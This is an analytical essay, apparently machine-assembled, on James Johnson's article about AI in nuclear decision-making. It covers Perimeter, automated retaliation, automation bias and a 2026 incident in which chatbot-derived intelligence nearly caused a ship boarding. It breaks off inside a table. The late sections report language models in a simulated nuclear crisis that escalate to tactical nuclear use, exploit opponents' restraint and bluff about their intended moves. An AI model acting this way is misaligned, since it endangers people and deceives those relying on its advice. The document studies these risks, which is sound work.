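# James Johnson's "Dr. Strangelove Redux?" and the delegation of nuclear decisions to AI

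## What Johnson's article asks and argues

Since the Cold War, the United States and Russia have relied on computers to watch for missile attacks and to help direct their nuclear forces. *Delegating strategic decision-making to machines: Dr. Strangelove Redux?* (2022), James Johnson's article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, considers whether artificial intelligence (AI) should take on more of this work and what would follow if it did. Johnson asks whether AI in strategic decision-making will be stabilizing, making war between nuclear powers less likely, or destabilizing, making it more likely. He argues that it will be destabilizing if military planners come to treat machine advice as a cure for the weaknesses of human judgment. He thinks commanders are unlikely to knowingly let a computer fire missiles, and he worries more about leaders who still formally make the decisions but have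 stopped thinking independently of the software.

*Delegating strategic decision-making to machines* appeared online on 30 April 2020 and in print two years later, in volume 45, issue 3, pages 439–477. Johnson was then a postdoctoral research fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, which posted a notice of the article, *Dr. Strangelove Redux?* (2020), the next day. The author's manuscript has 36 pages before the bibliography. The first part covers how and why militaries might use AI in strategic decisions, and the second covers what happens when states join AI to their nuclear command systems. About ten pages of proposals for dialogue and arms control follow. Johnson returned to the subject in a chapter of his book, *Artificial intelligence and the future of warfare* (2021).

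### From warning to launch order

The systems at issue are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They consist of the sensors, command posts, links and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. In *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count over 250 components in the American system, much of which is antiquated. The Pentagon assigns the system five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing the forces, and managing them, which means keeping them trained, maintained and ready.

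In a missile attack on the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the launch within minutes, and ground radars would then track the missiles in flight. The warning system uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). According to a companion paper by the Service, the President then joins an emergency conference call with the Secretary of Defense and the most senior military officers, who assess the attack and explain the options. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the President, who can pick a prepared war plan from the briefcase that a military aide carries, confirm his identity with personal codes, and send the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces.

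This machinery has to satisfy what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. Weapons must always work when the President orders their use, and they must never go off by accident or without presidential authority. Specialists call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control, terms that Johnson takes from Larsen (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. Strategic Command measures the "always" half as the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and perform every action it requires, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. Software that speeds an order through a damaged network makes "always" easier to achieve, but it also makes "never" harder to guarantee if it errs or someone hacks it.

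The Congressional Research Service estimates that a long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the US, and one from a submarine closer to US shores perhaps half as long. If the President wants to fire before the attacking warheads land, detection, assessment, briefing, decision and launch must fit within that time. Some analysts estimate that this would leave the President less than ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, calculates two to three minutes at best. Johnson also gives a figure of under three minutes, but for an earlier stage, in which operators at NORAD, the US-Canadian aerospace defense command, assess and confirm the first indications of an attack. Designers of warning systems can gain time by accepting some risk of false warnings, as US doctrine does for regional attacks, according to the Nautilus Institute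 (2026).

These figures apply to a launch under attack, but a President can also wait. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, and submarine-based missiles might survive an attack on US territory. Strategists call the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability.

Second-strike capability is also the basis of strategic stability, a term that Johnson uses throughout but never defines. It usually means that no nuclear state has a strong incentive to strike first. During a crisis, this is called crisis stability. If both sides can retaliate whatever happens, neither gains by going first or needs to hurry. If one side believes that a first strike could destroy its forces or cut its leaders off from them, it has a reason to fire early and on weaker evidence. Its opponent, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier. Johnson mentions two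 ways AI could upset this balance, sensors that find mobile missile launchers and cyberattacks on warning networks, but his main concern is software that shapes how leaders judge the other side.

### Informing, recommending and launching

"AI in nuclear command" can mean that a machine informs a decision, recommends one, or makes one and launches weapons. Johnson does not always signal when he switches between these meanings, so distinguishing them is helpful.

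Machines already inform nuclear decisions in the United States. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes algorithms in the US warning system that merge raw sensor feeds and characterize possible threats, and others that track the readiness of nuclear forces without anyone having to poll the units. Software in command centers comes close to recommending actions by presenting leaders with options and their consequences when time is short. Letting a machine launch weapons would require pre-delegation, which means giving a subordinate or a machine, in advance, the authority to use force when stated conditions are met. The US systems that Saltini and colleagues describe have no such authority, although some of them compose authenticated launch messages at machine speed once a human has decided.

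Most of Johnson's argument is about decision-support systems, although the word "delegating" in his title suggests letting AI launch nuclear weapons. A decision-support system is software that gathers information, interprets it or recommends actions while a human formally decides.

### The argument

Johnson starts by saying that nuclear-armed states generally agree they should not pre-delegate decisions bearing directly on nuclear command and control to machines, even if the technology allowed it, partly because machine-learning systems are hard to explain and predict. Presidents Biden and Xi later took a similar position, agreeing in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. But these are declared policies, which governments can change. Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework requires nuclear states to keep a human in the loop, meaning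 that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out.

Johnson argues that states will nonetheless adopt decision-support systems, and he points to concrete programs. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the Pentagon to pursuing technologies such as machine learning to make strategic decisions faster and more effective. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had designed a planning aid named Deep Green to help commanders anticipate an adversary's intentions, and an algorithm named RAID to predict the goals, movements and even emotions of enemy forces up to five hours ahead. Chinese analysts were studying deep learning for satellite images to support early warning, though Johnson found no unambiguous evidence in open sources that China used AI in its NC3 or planned to do so soon. Much of this software is for the battlefield rather than nuclear command, but Johnson's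 prediction has held up. Saltini and colleagues report that in 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, described AI as "central" to modernizing NC3, while insisting that human judgment would remain the final authority.

Johnson then claims that there is no sharp line between tactical support and strategic decisions. A surveillance or early-warning tool officially only supports decisions, but its reports and threat rankings shape what a leader decides. Suppose that image-recognition software labels a column of trucks as missile launchers moving into firing position. An analyst passes the label on, a commander raises the alert level, and the other side responds in kind. Both arsenals are on alert by the time the President joins the conference, even though nobody delegated a decision to the software.

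Johnson concludes that support tools risk replacing the critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition of human commanders. Empathy here means the ability to work out what an opponent intends. It matters because a military move in a crisis can signal a willingness to fight and a wish to avoid fighting at the same time. Johnson expects machines to be worse than people at reading such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. The replacement would happen through automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence themselves.

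Johnson argues more convincingly that AI can influence strategic decisions than that it displaces human judgment. Few would dispute that a support tool can affect such decisions, but so can a map, a staff officer or an intelligence summary. Johnson also needs to show that AI displaces judgment more than these do, or with worse results, and he asserts this more than he demonstrates it. He concedes that human judgment is a poor baseline, prone to groupthink, fatigue and attachment to sunk costs. In a section on AI as a "double-edged sword", he allows that it could harden NC3 against attack and make accidents from human error less likely. He suggests there that AI might give commanders more time to decide, and in the conclusion that it could further reduce their time, but he doesn't settle which effect would be greater.

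Johnson also imagines a crisis in which a third party leaks false data about the movement of State A's mobile nuclear missiles. State B cannot verify the data, comes under public pressure to respond, and escalates because it believes it is under attack. The danger is plausible, but it would exist even if neither state had automated any part of its decision-making, so it lends little support to the claim about delegation.

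Johnson's thesis is stronger in the manuscript's abstract than in the published one. The manuscript's abstract says that AI decision-support tools "will be fundamentally destabilizing", then adds a sentence fragment, beginning "In particular, if", about planners who see AI as a panacea. Taken literally, this means the tools are destabilizing in any event, and especially so when planners trust them too much. The published abstract says the tools will be destabilizing *if* planners come to see them as a panacea, and the center's notice of 1 May 2020 has the same conditional wording. The body of the manuscript supports this milder reading, since Johnson writes there that such tools are "not necessarily destabilizing". The unconditional claim would count against any use of AI in decision support, whereas the conditional one leaves open the empirical question of whether planners really do defer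 to machines in this way.

Johnson has since put the matter in different ways. In a July 2022 essay for the website War on the Rocks, he wrote that AI in isolation is unlikely to be a strategic game changer and will more probably reinforce the destabilizing effects of other advanced weapons. In a piece for CSIS, a Washington think tank, he was more skeptical of the technology's abilities, arguing that it cannot reliably or safely complement humans, let alone replace them, in understanding the strategic environment.

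### The doomsday machine in the subtitle

In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday machine retaliates automatically for a nuclear attack, and nobody can switch it off. The film brings to mind the idea that a state might automate its retaliation so that enemies believe the threat. Johnson's article devotes only one paragraph to this idea, on page 13 of the manuscript, although other writers often cite the article for it. Perimeter, the Soviet and now Russian system for ensuring nuclear retaliation if an attack has destroyed the leadership, appears only in a footnote, where Johnson records that a Russian general confirmed its existence in 2011.

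Johnson mentions the doomsday machine in passing to illustrate a different fear, that a machine without empathy will relentlessly pursue a pre-set goal with results nobody intended. *AI and the Bomb* (2020), the short version of the article that the Modern War Institute at West Point published a week later, keeps that mention but leaves out Perimeter and the paragraph on making threats believable. That idea deserves examination, but it is a side remark in an article about decision support.

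### Method and picture of AI

Johnson makes a conceptual argument from existing literature and presents no new data. He uses findings from psychology, work in strategic studies and reports on military programs to infer likely effects. Most of the evidence is in the manuscript's 158 notes, and he qualifies most claims in the main text with "might", "could" or "would likely". This caution is reasonable for a forecast, but it gives the reader little sense of how large any of these effects would be.

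Johnson writes about the AI of the late 2010s. He begins part one with two game-playing systems from DeepMind. AlphaGo defeated the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaStar beat a leading professional at the strategy video game StarCraft II three years later. He infers from their successes that planners may come to regard machine decisions as equal or superior to human ones. But the systems' limits make him doubt that AI could give reliable nuclear warning. Such systems usually learn from vast datasets, and no such data exist for nuclear attacks, so a warning algorithm would have to train almost entirely on simulations. He cites a forecast that AI might play aspects of military wargames at superhuman level by 2040, and reports in a note that most researchers expected AI of human-like generality to be several decades away, if it came at all.

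Johnson's article does not cover today's language models, which can discuss a crisis in prose without any special nuclear dataset. Saltini and colleagues report that by 2025 OpenAI had arranged for researchers with security clearances at three US nuclear weapons laboratories to test its reasoning models, and that Anthropic was evaluating one of its own models with the agency that oversees those laboratories. These are research projects, not components of NC3, but they change the balance of Johnson's case. The lack of real attack data is still an obstacle for a machine that has to classify radar tracks, but a language model can offer fluent strategic advice without such data, and this is the kind of support most likely to replace a commander's own thinking.

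## Automating retaliation to make a threat believable

Automated retaliation is meant to make nuclear threats believable, which is one of the oldest problems in nuclear strategy. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and a nuclear threat against a country that can reply in kind is hard to believe. Carrying it out would invite the destruction of one's own cities, so a sensible leader would probably back down, and the opponent knows this. The doubt is greatest when a state threatens nuclear war on behalf of an ally. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recall in *Out of the Loop* that the French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris". A threat to answer a nuclear attack on one's own territory is easier to believe, because by then the victim has much less left to lose.

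The economist Thomas Schelling looked to the game of chicken for a way to make threats believable. Two drivers speed toward each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other watches, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Throwing out the wheel is a credible commitment, a threat or promise that others believe because its maker can no longer easily go back on it. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn used the same image in *On Escalation* (1965).

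Schelling also saw that a leader can put pressure on an opponent by making war more likely, without promising to start one. He imagined two mountain climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other will not believe him. But if he edges toward the drop, the risk of a fatal slip rises for both, and the other may give in.

States can raise the risk of nuclear war by letting lower-ranking officers launch weapons, putting missiles on hair-trigger alert, or staking a leader's reputation on a public threat. Barring an accident, somebody still has to choose to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a machine would commit a state more firmly to its threat, because a computer would not weigh the costs of nuclear war unless somebody programmed it to. They concede that some human choice would remain, since people would design the machine, switch it on and perhaps keep a way to override it.

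### An illustrative example

An example with invented numbers shows how the commitment is supposed to work. Suppose a challenger gains 10 if it crosses a line unpunished, loses 1,000 in a nuclear war, and gets zero if it stays put. If crossing leads to a launch with probability *p*, the challenger's expected payoff from crossing is 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*. Crossing stops being worthwhile once *p* exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%.

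If the challenger expects a human leader to launch with a probability of 0.5%, crossing is worth about 5, so the challenger crosses. If it knows that a machine will launch with a probability of 50%, crossing is worth −495, so it does not cross. But if the defender keeps the machine secret, the challenger still expects 0.5% and crosses. The probability of war is then 50%, a hundred times higher than with the human leader.

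Even a machine that everyone knows about endangers the defender, because a faulty sensor or a software error could set it off without provocation. Suppose the defender has matching stakes, losing 10 if the challenger crosses unpunished and 1,000 in a war. With a human in charge, the defender expects to lose about 15 per crisis. With a known machine, the challenger does not cross, and the defender's expected loss is 1,000 times the chance of an unprovoked launch. The machine is therefore better for the defender only if that chance is below about 1.5% per crisis. At 1%, the defender's expected loss falls to 10, but nuclear war is twice as likely as with a human in charge.

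Johnson objects that a state would find it difficult to demonstrate its automation before a crisis. It would then have given up its own flexibility without telling anyone, as with the secret machine in the example. He borrows an image from Kahn and compares this to tearing out the steering wheel without being able to throw it from the window. He expects this to make the crisis less stable.

Johnson doesn't explain why it is so difficult for a state to demonstrate that its retaliation is automated, but some reasons are obvious. In a game of chicken, a driver can see the other's steering wheel land on the road, but nobody outside a bunker can see whether a program is running or whether its owners have kept a hidden override. An announcement might be a bluff, and a state that opened its software to inspection would show its opponent how to disable it.

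The objection is serious but not decisive, because a challenger with so much to lose doesn't need to be sure that the announcement is true. If the challenger gives it only a 10% chance of being true, it puts the overall chance of a launch at a little over 5%, well above the 1% that is enough to deter it. But a state could get the same benefit by announcing a machine it had never built, so opponents would have good reason to discount such announcements.

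### How Perimeter works

The best-known real system of this kind is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which went on combat duty in January 1985. Some American writers have proposed copying it. The nuclear analyst Podvig (2026) explains in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that Perimeter is, strictly speaking, only one of several channels for sending launch orders. "Dead Hand" is a loose name for the wider Soviet arrangements for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership.

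The journalist Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, described the sequence with the help of Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system:

1. A high official switches the system on in a crisis. Podvig calls this the preliminary command, and says that leaders would normally give it only after the early-warning network had detected a missile attack.
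2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If the sensors register explosions, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If a link still works and there are no further signs of attack for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone is alive to give the order.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the crew on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
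5. If the crew decides to fire, command rockets take off from hardened silos and broadcast the launch order as they fly across the country. Surviving missiles in silos then launch without any action by their own crews.

These are fixed if/then rules, and a state needs no AI to implement them.

Accounts differ over what the crew in the bunker does. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, revealed the system in the New York Times after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. In *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reconstructed an exercise of 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent a message containing part of the unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow, which ordered the launch of a communications rocket from a test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which launched toward the Kamchatka peninsula. According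 to Blair, a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest was "totally automated".

In later accounts, the crew decides whether to launch. Yarynich, who had been Blair's source, later clarified that people in the protected command post had the final say, according to *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?* by the exiled Kremlin critic Khodorkovsky (2026). David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet arms programs, called the system "partially automatic" in West Hawaii Today (2012) and described a handful of duty officers in buried concrete spheres who might have to decide. Yarynich told Thompson that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985. He said that if there were explosions and all communications were broken, the people in the bunker "can" launch, and he stressed that word.

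The later version is probably right, but Hoffman and Thompson both drew on Yarynich, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's defense industry department, is better evidence. In it, he complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was getting too little attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system to automatic when war seemed imminent and formally notified the adversary. This would have been an attempt to make the threat believable by visibly giving up control over retaliation. Podvig concludes from the memorandum that the Soviets did not run the system in automatic mode at the time.

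He also doubts that the crew makes much difference. If an officer's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, the designers could just as well have wired the light to the lock. Thompson similarly suggested to Yarynich that a soldier alone in a bunker would follow his checklist if every sensor showed that his country had been destroyed. Yarynich replied that he couldn't say whether he would push the button himself.

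One episode suggests that crews do not always obey. In the 1970s the Rocket Forces' command center sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognized the error. But those officers were serving in peacetime and had good reason to suspect a mistake. A crew that had lost contact with Moscow after reports of nuclear explosions would have much less reason to doubt the command.

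### Why the Soviets kept it secret

Keeping Perimeter secret made no sense if the aim was to frighten the United States, and Yarynich told Hoffman that hiding it was "utter stupidity". George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state for most of his presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. Neither had Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when the military created it. The Americans, by contrast, told the Soviets that they kept aircraft aloft with crews who could order retaliation if the command centers on the ground were destroyed. Blair saw this pre-delegation to commanders instead of machinery as the American version of the doomsday machine.

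The Soviet military feared that the United States would find a way to disable Perimeter if it knew about the system. Thompson gives more weight to another explanation for the secrecy, which he heard from Yarynich and from Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official. They said that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, which it could do without the Americans knowing about it. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners assumed that they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first impact. A leader deciding that quickly might mistake a flock of geese for an attack and launch. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, confident that the Soviet Union would retaliate if the attack was real. Explosions on Soviet soil would also be much easier to confirm than launches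 thousands of miles away.

The explanation is coherent and fits Podvig's account of Soviet planning, which since the early 1970s had relied mainly on absorbing an attack and then retaliating. But it comes from two insiders looking back, one of whom had helped build the system, and neither cites a crisis in which a Soviet leader held back because of Perimeter. If they are right, automation can make a crisis more stable by protecting a state's second-strike capability, which removes a reason to fire early. Johnson omits this possibility from his paragraph on automated threats. He does say that states with vulnerable forces, such as North Korea or perhaps China, may be more inclined to automate, and they could be drawn to it for the same reason.

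Perimeter, or something very like it, is still in service. In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), the Sunday Times and the Russian investigative group Dossier Center reported on a large upgrade of a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Podvig rejects the word "reactivated" because Russia had never deactivated the system. The Soviets began building the bunker in 1982, and he considers it a normal part of a command system meant to survive an attack, and one of several reserve command posts.

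Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who took part in the upgrade, wrote that the system can now work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In automatic mode, once leaders have activated the system and its conditions are met, it can launch without a further human decision. Podvig says that this capability already existed in the 1980s. No public evidence shows that Russia has ever used the automatic mode or decided when it would do so. Khalin made his claim in a newspaper for veterans of the missile forces, whereas Belyakov, in his memorandum, envisaged formal notice to the adversary.

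### Testing automated threats on the British

The Soviets never announced Perimeter, so we can't learn from its history whether an announced machine makes a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin has warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. The first version of the warning was ambiguous and did not threaten nuclear use. In the next, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries if NATO used either. Some respondents read that Putin would keep control of the decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Respondents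 then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it.

Making the nuclear threat explicit had a clear effect, with or without a machine. In the first study, 35% of respondents thought nuclear use more likely than not after the ambiguous warning, against 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. The additional effect of automation was less regular:

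| Automated threat compared with explicit human threat | Study 1: 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | Study 2: about 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Study 3: 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher (20% against 10.9% "strongly opposed") | No significant difference | Slightly higher (3.0 against 2.8 on a seven-point scale) |
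| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The wording of Study 1 may explain part of its result. The automated version told respondents that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, which comes close to telling them the answer. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and its counterpart about Putin from Study 2, because a real system might well include an override. They used the milder wording again for the members of Parliament (MPs), each of whom read both versions in random order.

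Schwartz and Horowitz fairly call their evidence on automation "somewhat inconsistent". In their theory, automation makes a launch seem more likely, so the target backs down. Only Study 1 supports both steps. In Study 2, the public found the automated threat more believable but was not clearly more willing to give in to it. The MPs were a little more willing to give in but did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought a machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

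The effect on MPs was also small, at 0.18 points on the seven-point scale, or about 9 percentage points less support for crossing the line. The p-values, about 0.04 and 0.01, seem from their description to come from one-sided tests. If so, the usual two-sided tests would roughly double them.

The MPs' answers are also hard to reconcile with a simple deterrence calculation. On average they put the chance of nuclear use at nearly 40% whether or not a machine was in charge, and still did not turn against crossing the line, whereas the challenger in the worked example gave up at 1%. Perhaps the MPs cared a great deal about defending an ally, or didn't equate a single nuclear weapon with all-out war. Or perhaps the percentages they entered in the survey weren't beliefs they would act on. In any case, the 12.3 points in Study 1 are a poor guide to what a government would gain by automating its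 threats.

Explicit nuclear threats also had a downside for Russia, because they increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament among the public in Study 1. Automating the threat did not significantly strengthen that reaction, so a leader already willing to threaten nuclear war openly might see little further political disadvantage in automation.

The experiments can't test Johnson's objection, because every respondent who read about the automated threat also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about whether the system is on could weaken the threat, and leave the question for future research. In a real crisis, the agencies would have to find out whether the Russian software was running, and then persuade their governments that they were right.

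The threat in the experiments was also coercive, meant to protect a conquest, whereas Perimeter exists to retaliate for a nuclear attack. A threat to retaliate is believable enough without a machine, so automation adds more credibility to a coercive threat. Automating a coercive threat would also carry a greater risk of launching by mistake. Perimeter's rules require nuclear explosions on home soil and lost communication with the leadership before anyone can fire. The imagined Russian system would fire as soon as early-warning sensors reported a conventional missile or a strike aircraft, during a war in which both sides had many of both.

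## How machine advice can become the decision

Even if a state never lets a machine launch a weapon, software can shape what its leaders believe before they decide. A warning passes from sensors and intelligence sources to the people who assess it, and then to leaders, who judge what the other side intends. Errors can enter at any of these stages, though the evidence is much better for some stages than for others.

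### False and forged evidence

A warning algorithm trained on simulated attacks, for lack of real ones, would learn only from attacks its designers had imagined. If a harmless event resembled one of them and the algorithm took it for a real attack, there might be no earlier case to reveal the mistake.

Real data can mislead too. During the Cold War, the Soviets built a computer program called VRYAN to warn their leaders of a surprise American nuclear strike. Johnson notes that its data were often biased, which fed the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking first-strike superiority. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later said that officers abroad reported alarming signs they didn't believe, because Moscow had asked for them. A better algorithm would not have fixed this, since the bias came from the people supplying the reports.

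Designers of warning systems also have to balance false positives, which are warnings of attacks that are not happening, against false negatives, which are failures to warn of real attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes one assessment a day and that a real attack comes on one day in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years. Only about 1% of its alarms will be real. Designers could make it more sensitive, so that it misses one attack in 1,000 instead of one in 100. If it then raises a false alarm on one day in 100, only about 0.1% of its alarms will be real.

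The same alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000, an alarm from the original system is about 50% likely to be real. Leaders would be right to take it more seriously, but a false alarm would also do the most harm then. Johnson adds that after an alert, even routine troop movements can look menacing.

A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the first's. If both sensors have the original error rates and an alarm requires both, false alarms fall to one day in a million, and about 91% of alarms are real even in peacetime. The American system uses two independent sources for this reason. Much of the benefit would disappear if one program interpreted both feeds and made the same mistake with each.

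States may also prefer different errors. Johnson uses the two terms more narrowly, for errors in telling nuclear weapons from conventional ones. He reports that Chinese planners worry more about mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one, because they fear their warning systems could not cope with a disarming American strike. The United States generally worries more about the opposite mistake. If each side tuned its software accordingly, China's would be more likely than America's to classify a conventional strike as nuclear.

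An adversary might also forge the evidence. In Johnson's scenario, a third party leaks false data about State A's mobile missiles, perhaps by posting a fake satellite image on an open-source platform. Johnson concedes in a note that State B might not escalate. Software could expose the forgery, or State A could reassure State B through a back channel.

Such a forgery would be more dangerous if State B's warning software took in social media, because forged reports could raise the software's threat assessment before an analyst had examined them. Johnson asks whether warning systems should ignore social media, but doesn't answer. His real-world example is much milder than his scenario. In 2017, fake mobile and social media alerts told American military personnel to leave the Korean Peninsula, but the hoax did not start a conflict.

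### Why people accept a wrong answer

False evidence does less damage if the people who receive it check it. Johnson cites psychological research that found people are slow to trust algorithms, but trust them more as they prove reliable, even when there are signs that a particular answer is wrong. He expects military staff to start treating AI as an authority and following its recommendations blindly.

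Putting a human in the loop may not prevent this. People tend to make less effort when they share a task with others, which psychologists call social loafing, and Johnson reports a similar effect when they share one with a machine. An officer may check a warning less carefully because the software has already checked it, while the software's designers count on the officer to catch its mistakes. In a note, though, Johnson mentions that people who learned about automation bias and trained to resist it made fewer errors of certain kinds, so training may at least partly correct the problem.

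Automation bias has already contributed to deaths in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified the aircraft as missiles. Johnson notes that US Army investigators found automation bias was a factor. The humans in the loop had little time to question the classification.

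Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of an officer who rejected a machine's warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

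Petrov's decision shows that a human check can work, but not how often it would. He knew that the warning system was new, and he had doubts about it. An officer who had used a reliable system for years would have had less reason to doubt it, so improving a warning system could make its remaining errors harder to catch.

Experiments are a better guide to how common deference is. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and leveled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the results may not apply to trained officers. But the results count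 against the idea that everybody defers to machines, and they suggest that a short introduction to AI could leave people more prone to automation bias than no introduction at all.

Language models may also encourage deference in other ways, because they give reasons as well as answers. Defense One (2026) reported on Wharton research finding that people who use these models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the model's judgment even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users gives people false confidence in what they already believe. An analyst who suspects that a ship is carrying weapons might therefore get agreement from a chatbot when they need a second opinion.

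Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to help write up the answer in the military's usual report format, so the error reached other officers in a form they were used to trusting.

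Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation. Schuler does not identify these officials, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, who shared responsibility for it. The story rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". That is one person's judgment, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest.

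The case is nonetheless good evidence for Johnson's claim that a tool which officially only supports decisions can drive them. Nobody had delegated the decision to board the ship, yet a chatbot's answer had started the operation. It is weaker evidence that AI makes intelligence worse overall, because American agencies reached false conclusions about Iraqi weapons in 2002 without any chatbot. The human check also worked in the end, because officials had time to go back to the sources. A President with less than ten minutes to decide on a nuclear launch would have much less chance to check them.

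### Reading an opponent's signals

Even with accurate evidence, leaders have to work out what the other side means by its actions. Johnson expected machines to be worse than people at this, especially when an opponent was trying to de-escalate.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and then chose its actual one from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither had to do what it had announced.

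The models were fairly good at predicting each other's moves. On Payne's scale of options, the first use of tactical nuclear weapons scored 450 and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models also detected opponents' bluffs and sometimes exploited them.

But the forecasts could be badly wrong when a deadline approached. On turn 11 of one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on an earlier nuclear threat as a possible sign of weakening resolve. It predicted a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Across all its games, GPT-5.2's median peak score rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their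 effect from that of other scenario details.

None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The most accommodating action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they also exploited their opponents' restraint. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline, and it lost every one it played against another model. Its opponents correctly predicted that it would not hit back hard, so they kept pushing. Johnson feared that machines would miss signals of restraint, but these models often recognized them and took advantage.

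Payne reports how often each model reached four levels of escalation:

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
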